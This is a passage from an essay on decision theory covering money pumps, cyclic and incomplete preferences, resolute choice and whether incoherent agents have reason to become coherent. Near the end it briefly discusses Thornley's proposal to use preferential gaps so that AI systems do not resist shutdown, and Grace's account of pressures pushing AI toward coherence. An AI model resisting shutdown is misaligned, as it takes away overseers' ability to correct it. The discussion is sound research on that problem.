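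Nishimura proves that no other rule satisfies six conditions he considers reasonable. These include never inferring a preference the person didn't reveal, keeping any preference that isn't part of a cycle, and giving the same result when the options are relabelled. He calls a rule that treats everyone as indifferent between all options "most certainly unattractive", because it ignores people's answers even when they make no mistakes.

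However, the rule requires a comparison between every pair of options. If some comparisons are missing, it can discard preferences that aren't in any cycle, and Nishimura leaves open what to do instead. *The Rational Core of Preference Relations* (Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok, 2018) develops a related method for risky options, which also requires the surviving preferences to satisfy the independence condition of expected utility theory.

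The assumption that an agent has coherent preferences behind its mistakes matters most when the core turns indifference into a strict preference. This seems right for the coffee drinker who can't taste small differences in sugar, and the core recovers the full order of all 401 cups. The core also ranks the apple strictly above $1, though the two-price agent says they're equally good. If the agent has a hidden value for the apple between $1 and $2, that ranking is correct. But the agent may have no such value and may simply use two prices, in which case the core has replaced the agent's stated indifference with a preference the agent never had.

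## Whether an incoherent agent has reason to become coherent

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function can represent these preferences, but that alone gives the person no reason to change them. The usual reason given is that they will waste money, which Yudkowsky illustrates with this example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

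1. The person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and pays a penny to have pineapple instead.
2. Before the pineapple slice arrives, someone offers them onion at no extra charge. They accept.
3. They then accept a free swap from onion to mushroom.

They now have the slice they started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better, in this case keeping the mushroom slice and the penny. He doesn't say how they should sort out their preferences, only that there must be a better way to live than paying to go in circles.

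Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) traces the name to 1965 and the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited the example to Norman Dalkey. In the example, Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when it costs him $500 in salary, but not when it costs him $1,000. He pays the department head $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to move from associate to full professor. Since he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, the head can then charge him again to return to the position he started in.

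Gustafsson doubts that the three authors meant to show Mr S. paying for something he could have kept for free. They may only have meant that he would regret whichever job he chose.

The person with the pizza might try to escape by never paying for a swap. Gustafsson answers that a strict preference must have some margin, so if they really prefer pineapple to mushroom, they would give up something, perhaps a tiny amount, to get it. They could give up anything they want more of, not just money, and someone who doesn't care about money isn't irrational to lose it.

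### Whether losing the penny is bad

Grace objects that, to the person making these trades, losing the penny isn't obviously bad. Their preferences form this cycle:

mushroom, penny lost ≻ onion, penny lost ≻ pineapple, penny lost ≻ mushroom, penny kept ≻ mushroom, penny lost.

The person has made a loss according to their last preference alone, but a series of improvements according to the other three. Grace asks why they should reform because of that one preference and ignore the others. An agent that can value anything at any amount can say that it would be better to become more coherent, or equally that it would be better to become less so.

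One reply is that an incoherent agent has reason to become coherent because it still strictly prefers more money to less. Grace herself argues this about the assistant that overpaid for a gym membership. Its overall policy gives away money for nothing, and it prefers money to nothing, so it has a reason to change the policy. But she adds in a note that a truly incoherent creature may have no reason to reform by its own standards. The objection to this reply is that the person with the pizza also strictly prefers every swap. If one strict preference is enough to give them a reason, they also have a reason to make each swap in the loop.

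The two sides aren't quite equal, because the person can directly compare a mushroom slice and a penny with a mushroom slice alone, and they prefer to have the penny. To conclude that they're better off without the penny, they would have to chain three preferences together by transitivity, which their preferences violate. But they considered the three swaps one at a time, liked each one, and never had to compare the start of the series with the end. The money-pump argument therefore needs a further reason to judge the series by comparing its start and end instead of by each swap.

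Even if the person had that reason, it would follow only that they should avoid going round the circle, not that they should change their preferences.

### What a repair costs

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an incoherent person who stops wasting pennies to become coherent will act against one of their preferences wherever they stop. This drawback is easy to miss because they seem only to be saving money.

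| Where the person stops | Preference they act against |
|---|---|
| Mushroom | Pineapple over mushroom |
| Pineapple | Onion over pineapple |
| Onion | Mushroom over onion |

This hardly matters when the preferences are about pizza, but Carlsmith's own case is a puzzle about future populations. Someone thinks a utopia would be improved by making everyone in it happier and adding extra people with worthwhile lives, and improved again by sharing happiness out equally and raising the total. Repeating such steps leads to a vast population of barely happy lizards, which they think is much worse than the utopia. Each of these judgements reflects something they care about, and they might well care about it more than about a few dollars. Carlsmith suggests that if they just want money, practising public speaking might help them more than becoming coherent.

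Repairing incoherent preferences can still cost little. The person who values their three swaps at $3, $2 and $1 could lose $6 by making all three and ending up where they started, while giving up their weakest preference means forgoing a swap worth $1 to them. However, those prices measure only what each swap is worth to the person at the time, and leave out how much they would mind losing the preference. The person could also avoid the $6 loss and keep all their preferences by declining to trade.

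Carlsmith points out that an agent without a utility function can't be said to get more utility by becoming coherent. The person with the pizza could become coherent by dropping any one of their three preferences, and would then rank onion, pineapple or mushroom first, depending on which they dropped. All three possible successors would rather keep the penny, but they would order different pizzas, and the person currently has no scale for judging which successor does best.

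We could instead imagine each preference as a small agent inside the person, and say that all these agents would gain from a bargain. Carlsmith thinks this gives the preferences more structure than they have, since a preference for onion over pineapple concerns one kind of choice and isn't a wish for as much onion as possible.

If a person likes being consistent, that is only one more thing they care about, to weigh against whatever they would lose by becoming coherent. Carlsmith distinguishes incoherent preferences from outright contradiction. Someone can easily choose in a circle, but nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, however little they care about consistency.

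### A lottery over four fruits

Carlsmith also has an argument against cycles that doesn't involve losing money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. They have to choose between two lotteries:

- Lottery 1 gives apples or pears, with equal probability.
- Lottery 2 gives oranges or grapes, with equal probability.

Lottery 1 seems better because the agent prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the agent also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so lottery 2 seems better too. These four preferences form a cycle and support contradictory conclusions about which lottery is better.

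The argument depends on a dominance principle, which Carlsmith notes he misstated. As he wrote it, a lottery is better if, for each prize in the other lottery, it has a better prize that is at least as likely. That would rank an even chance of $3 or nothing above an even chance of $1 or $2, since $3 is better than either. Under a safer version, a lottery is better if we can pair its prizes with equally likely prizes in the other lottery so that it has the better prize in every pair. The fruit lotteries still lead to a contradiction under this version.

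The person can avoid the contradiction by rejecting the principle, but this has a serious drawback. Under Fishburn's theory of lotteries, for example, two comparisons of prizes favour Lottery 1 and two favour Lottery 2, and they cancel out if the four preferences are equally strong. Suppose a single coin decides both lotteries. Heads gives apples in one lottery and oranges in the other, and tails gives pears in one and grapes in the other. Lottery 1 then gives the fruit the person prefers however the coin lands, yet the person is still indifferent between the lotteries.

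This is a more serious problem for circular preferences than losing a penny, because it arises even when no one is exploiting the agent, and the principle is about as hard to deny as transitivity. Carlsmith expects many similar problems for anyone who tries to apply circular preferences to all their decisions. But he grants that someone who doesn't care about general principles could ignore the problem and pick either lottery.

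### Agents that see the trades coming

The person with the pizza didn't know which offers were coming. Gustafsson accepts that this weakens the argument, since losing to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. He therefore assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance.

The ordinary money pump then fails. Suppose the person holds mushroom and will be offered pineapple for it, then onion for the pineapple, then mushroom for the onion and a penny. Working backwards, they can see that if they had onion, they would pay the penny for mushroom. Accepting onion would therefore leave them with mushroom and a penny less, which they consider worse than pineapple. So they take the pineapple, refuse the onion and pay nothing.

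Gustafsson has a pump that works on this person too. The exploiter makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Keep the mushroom slice and pay a penny.
2. Swap the mushroom slice for onion.
3. Swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.

Someone who refuses all three offers keeps the mushroom slice for free. But they know they would accept the third offer, because they prefer pineapple to mushroom. Refusing the second offer would therefore get them pineapple, and they prefer onion to pineapple, so they would accept the second. Refusing the first would then get them onion, and they prefer mushroom to onion even at the cost of a penny. So they accept the first offer and pay a penny for a mushroom slice they could have had for free, even though they foresaw every step.

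An older money pump, in which the exploiter repeats rejected offers, also works on people with foresight, but it assumes that they trust themselves to choose well even after making a mistake. The version with the upfront payment assumes this trust only at points they could reach without making a mistake. If their preferences stay cyclic when we add a little money to every option, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers until they pay over $1,000,000.

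The same method works on the agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2, if a cent is enough to break each tie. The agent then prefers an apple and a cent to $2, $1.02 to an apple and a cent, and $2 to $1.02. Suppose it has $2 and expects an offer to swap the $2 for $1.02 and, if it refuses, a second offer to swap the $2 for an apple and a cent. It knows that it would accept the second offer, so it would accept the first to avoid ending up with the apple. It would therefore pay up to 97 cents now to avoid both offers and keep the rest of its money.

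Paying is a sensible choice for an agent with these preferences. Gustafsson criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are the only reason the agent can't count on keeping what it has.

But a bad result doesn't always show that preferences are at fault. Suppose someone gets an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little money, but must give it all back and pay a penalty if they accept every offer. Coherent people who like money seem to have a reason to accept each offer. Gustafsson replies that they can't be rationally required to accept them all, because someone who expected to accept all the later offers would refuse the first. He only sketches what they should do instead.

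### Sticking to a plan

The person facing the three offers could decide at the start to refuse them all, and then do so, keeping both the slice and the penny. This is called resolute choice. Gustafsson finds six accounts of how it might work and rejects all of them as defences of circular preferences.

| What the agent does after making a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan despite now preferring something else | Choosing against an overall preference is irrational |
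| Changes its preferences to fit the plan | The original preferences were at fault after all |
| Loses the ability to depart from the plan | This is an extra option, like being tied to a mast, and the original problem doesn't include it |
| Forms a second-order preference for keeping to plans | This belongs among its ordinary preferences |
| Counts breaking the plan, or losing to a pump, as part of the outcome | It shouldn't care about these for their own sake, and a lost chance is a sunk cost |
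| Follows the plan unless it prefers not to | It does prefer not to when it reaches the third offer |

The main dispute is about the first row. At the third offer, the person's plan is to keep mushroom, although they prefer pineapple. They can say that the plan has saved them a penny. Gustafsson thinks this was a good reason to make the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, because the choice is now between mushroom and pineapple, with no penny at stake. He assumes that only the options still available should matter to a choice. Carlsmith doesn't accept that it is irrational to keep a commitment against a later preference.

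Gustafsson's position would be stronger if the person could otherwise satisfy all their preferences. But their preferences form a circle, so they must leave at least one unsatisfied whenever all three toppings are available. It's hard to see why the preference relevant to the last offer should always take priority.

But plans only protect against trades the agent can foresee. Carlsmith imagines someone who chooses chocolate over vanilla, then finds out that strawberry is available and pays to switch to vanilla. How much an agent would lose to such surprises is an empirical question. The intransitive friend in his dialogue guesses that it wouldn't be much compared with having to accept the lizards.

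### Choosing from everything at once

A resolute agent has to choose a plan, which means choosing from the whole circle. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that this is the real problem with circular preferences. If all three slices are on the counter, the person will prefer another slice to whichever one they take. This problem arises even without an exploiter, and planning ahead doesn't solve it.

Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that we can't infer someone's preferences among three options from their preferences between pairs. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks that staying at home would be cowardly if he could go mountaineering, but that choosing Rome over mountaineering would just seem cultured. If he is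 offered all three options, he can happily go to Rome.

Describing the options in more detail would remove Maurice's circle, but Levy accepts that this won't remove every circle. Even when the agent must treat staying at home as the same option in both pairs, its attitude might change when all three options are available. It could prefer C to A when those are the only two options, but not when B is also available.

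So circular preferences don't logically guarantee dissatisfaction. The reply is less convincing for pizza, where it's hard to see why having onion available should stop someone preferring pineapple to mushroom. They would also need a way to choose among the three toppings.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses one such way in reply to Chrisoula Andreou. Andreou thinks rational people can have circular preferences but must sometimes act against them. Her main example is a man wearing a device that causes pain. He earns money each time he turns it up by a notch too small to matter, and ends up in agony, although he would rather have no pain and no money. Andreou argues that comparisons between settings can't explain what he did wrong unless we also consider his judgements that some settings are good and others terrible.

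Thoma replies that comparisons are enough if we apply them to a whole series of choices. Under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, an agent shouldn't end up with an option if it could have had another that it prefers, and that it also prefers to everything the first option beats. These are the possible results of the penny trades:

| Result | Better than | Worse than |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, penny kept | Onion; mushroom with penny lost | Pineapple |
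| Pineapple, penny lost | Both mushroom results | Onion |
| Onion, penny lost | Pineapple | Both mushroom results |
| Mushroom, penny lost | Onion | Pineapple; mushroom with penny kept |

The rule excludes only the last row. The person prefers mushroom with the penny to mushroom without it, and mushroom with the penny also beats everything that mushroom without it beats. This partly answers Grace, because losing the penny still counts as a mistake when we consider all the person's preferences, including their preference for each swap. But the rule permits their circular preferences, so it gives them a reason to avoid losing the penny without giving them a reason to change those preferences.

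The rule doesn't always work. Suppose the two-price agent swaps $2 for an apple and a cent, then swaps those for $1.02. It has simply lost 98 cents. Yet the rule permits this, because $1.02 beats the apple and a cent, and $2 doesn't. (Thoma claims only that the rule will usually exclude such results.)

Andreou has a principle that does exclude it by forbidding an agent to end up with something identical to another available option except that it is worse in one respect. Thoma finds this principle very plausible, but argues that it rests on attitudes to particular features, such as wanting less pain or more money, rather than on preferences between whole options. People usually start deliberating from these attitudes and form an overall preference near the end, so that preference can misrepresent what they care about.

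This suggests a better reason to become coherent than the lost penny. If an agent wants more money and finds that its two prices for an apple keep losing it money, it can conclude that at least one price is a poor summary of what it wants. That gives it a reason to change the price but not to stop wanting money, which breaks the symmetry Grace described. But this reason doesn't apply to everyone with circular preferences. The person who prefers whichever topping wins on two of taste, price and healthiness may have summarized each comparison correctly.

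### Whether to fill preferential gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also end up worse off. Suppose the person who can't rank law against philosophy, whether or not law comes with a $1,000 raise, swaps law with the raise for philosophy, and then swaps philosophy for law without the raise. They had no preference against either swap, but they have lost $1,000.

Unlike the person with the circle, they could have avoided this by refusing one of the swaps, without going against any preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that such agents adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. He argues that an agent with foresight can follow this policy without acting against a strict preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive.

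Suppose the agent has turned down X and can now choose B or C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than X. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than X, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have given up X for a choice between two worse options. This proof doesn't apply to an agent with circular preferences, because its strict preferences aren't transitive.

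Gustafsson considers a similar policy and doubts that rationality requires it. If the agent has no preference between philosophy and the lower-paid law job, he sees nothing irrational in breaking its plan and taking the job. But Thornley only needs to show that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the loss, whether or not breaking the plan would be irrational.

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. If they have mushroom and the next offer is anchovy, they are stuck, because John vetoes anchovy even as a step towards pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. The post suggests a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

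Whether both gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they have a 25% chance of starting with mushroom and a 75% chance of starting with anchovy. They are then offered one swap, for anchovy if they have mushroom and for pepperoni if they have anchovy. We can use their earlier utilities to work out how well each does on average.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
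|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both vetoes end | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John's veto ends; David's ends with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The simple contract is bad for David, who loses a lot of anchovy. The randomized one keeps the chance of anchovy the same and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so both parties are better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank either against a third. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, and that agents will tend to fill the gaps in their preferences until a utility function can represent them.

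They also list problems with the argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they trade. They have to agree on how likely each offer is, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both. And they might not agree on how to share the gains.

Thornley replies that the loss comes not from the gaps in preferences but from the veto rule, which applies only to the current swap. A single agent that knows it will be offered pepperoni later can accept anchovy first, since it doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy. It will end up with anchovy or pepperoni, neither of which is worse than the mushroom it gave up, and it still hasn't ranked anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni.

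This reply works well for a single agent, but less well for two people. Once they have anchovy, David would rather keep it, and John knows this. Unless David can promise to accept pepperoni, John has a reason to veto the first swap. They need some sort of agreement, though not a complete ranking of pizzas.

Wentworth responds that agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that pepperoni will be on offer after anchovy. Thornley's agent can treat accepting anchovy as a lottery, and it may be unable to rank that lottery against mushroom. If so, Thornley thinks the agent makes no mistake by keeping the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell would say that it has passed up an available improvement. The two sides disagree about whether a chance of something better than mushroom should outweigh the risk of something the agent can't compare with it, and the agent's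 preferences don't settle this.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley proposed using gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and that design might not work if such systems tended to fill their gaps.

### Pressure from outside

An agent may become more coherent even if it has no reason of its own to do so. Grace distinguishes three ways the arguments could affect an AI system. The system might change its own preferences. Its designers, or a training process that selects for success, might make it more coherent. Or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. She works out only the first in detail and expects the other two to be similar.

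She argues that incoherence is wasteful. A company that rotates between three chief executives, for example, will spend a lot of effort undoing its own policies. An agent that stops wasting effort will pursue its goals more forcefully, and she expects its new goals to be much like its old ones. If it used to trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal.

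AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives four conditions that would have to hold, or something like them, for an entity to reform itself:

- It can detect the incoherence.
- The likely losses are large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

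The condition about motivation could fail in the way Grace's objection suggests. An entity might notice that losing money is equivalent to a series of good trades, and conclude that losing money is good. Whether it does so depends on how it works, and we can't determine that in advance from any argument about rationality.

Designers who would rather not lose money have a reason to fix a system that wastes theirs, whether or not the system itself has a reason to change. But this isn't really a pressure towards coherence. Grace describes someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and has a perfectly coherent AI that buys one for $15, because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The owner has the same kind of reason to change the AI. Designers want a system whose preferences match their own, so it will be coherent only to the extent that their preferences are.

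Competition favours agents that don't lose money, and some incoherent agents can avoid losing it. An agent with circular preferences that recognises money pumps and refuses the trades would survive as well as a coherent agent in any market where it can foresee the offers. So would an agent whose incoherent preferences only concern things nobody trades. An agent that values apples at two different prices and trades them all day would be much more likely to lose money.

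The strength of these pressures is unknown. Grace notes that people still violate expected utility theory after hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that computers have quickly done other things that took evolution that long. There may also have been pressures toward incoherence, since a social animal can benefit from hypocrisy. If a system has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, it's not obvious that the arguments apply to it.
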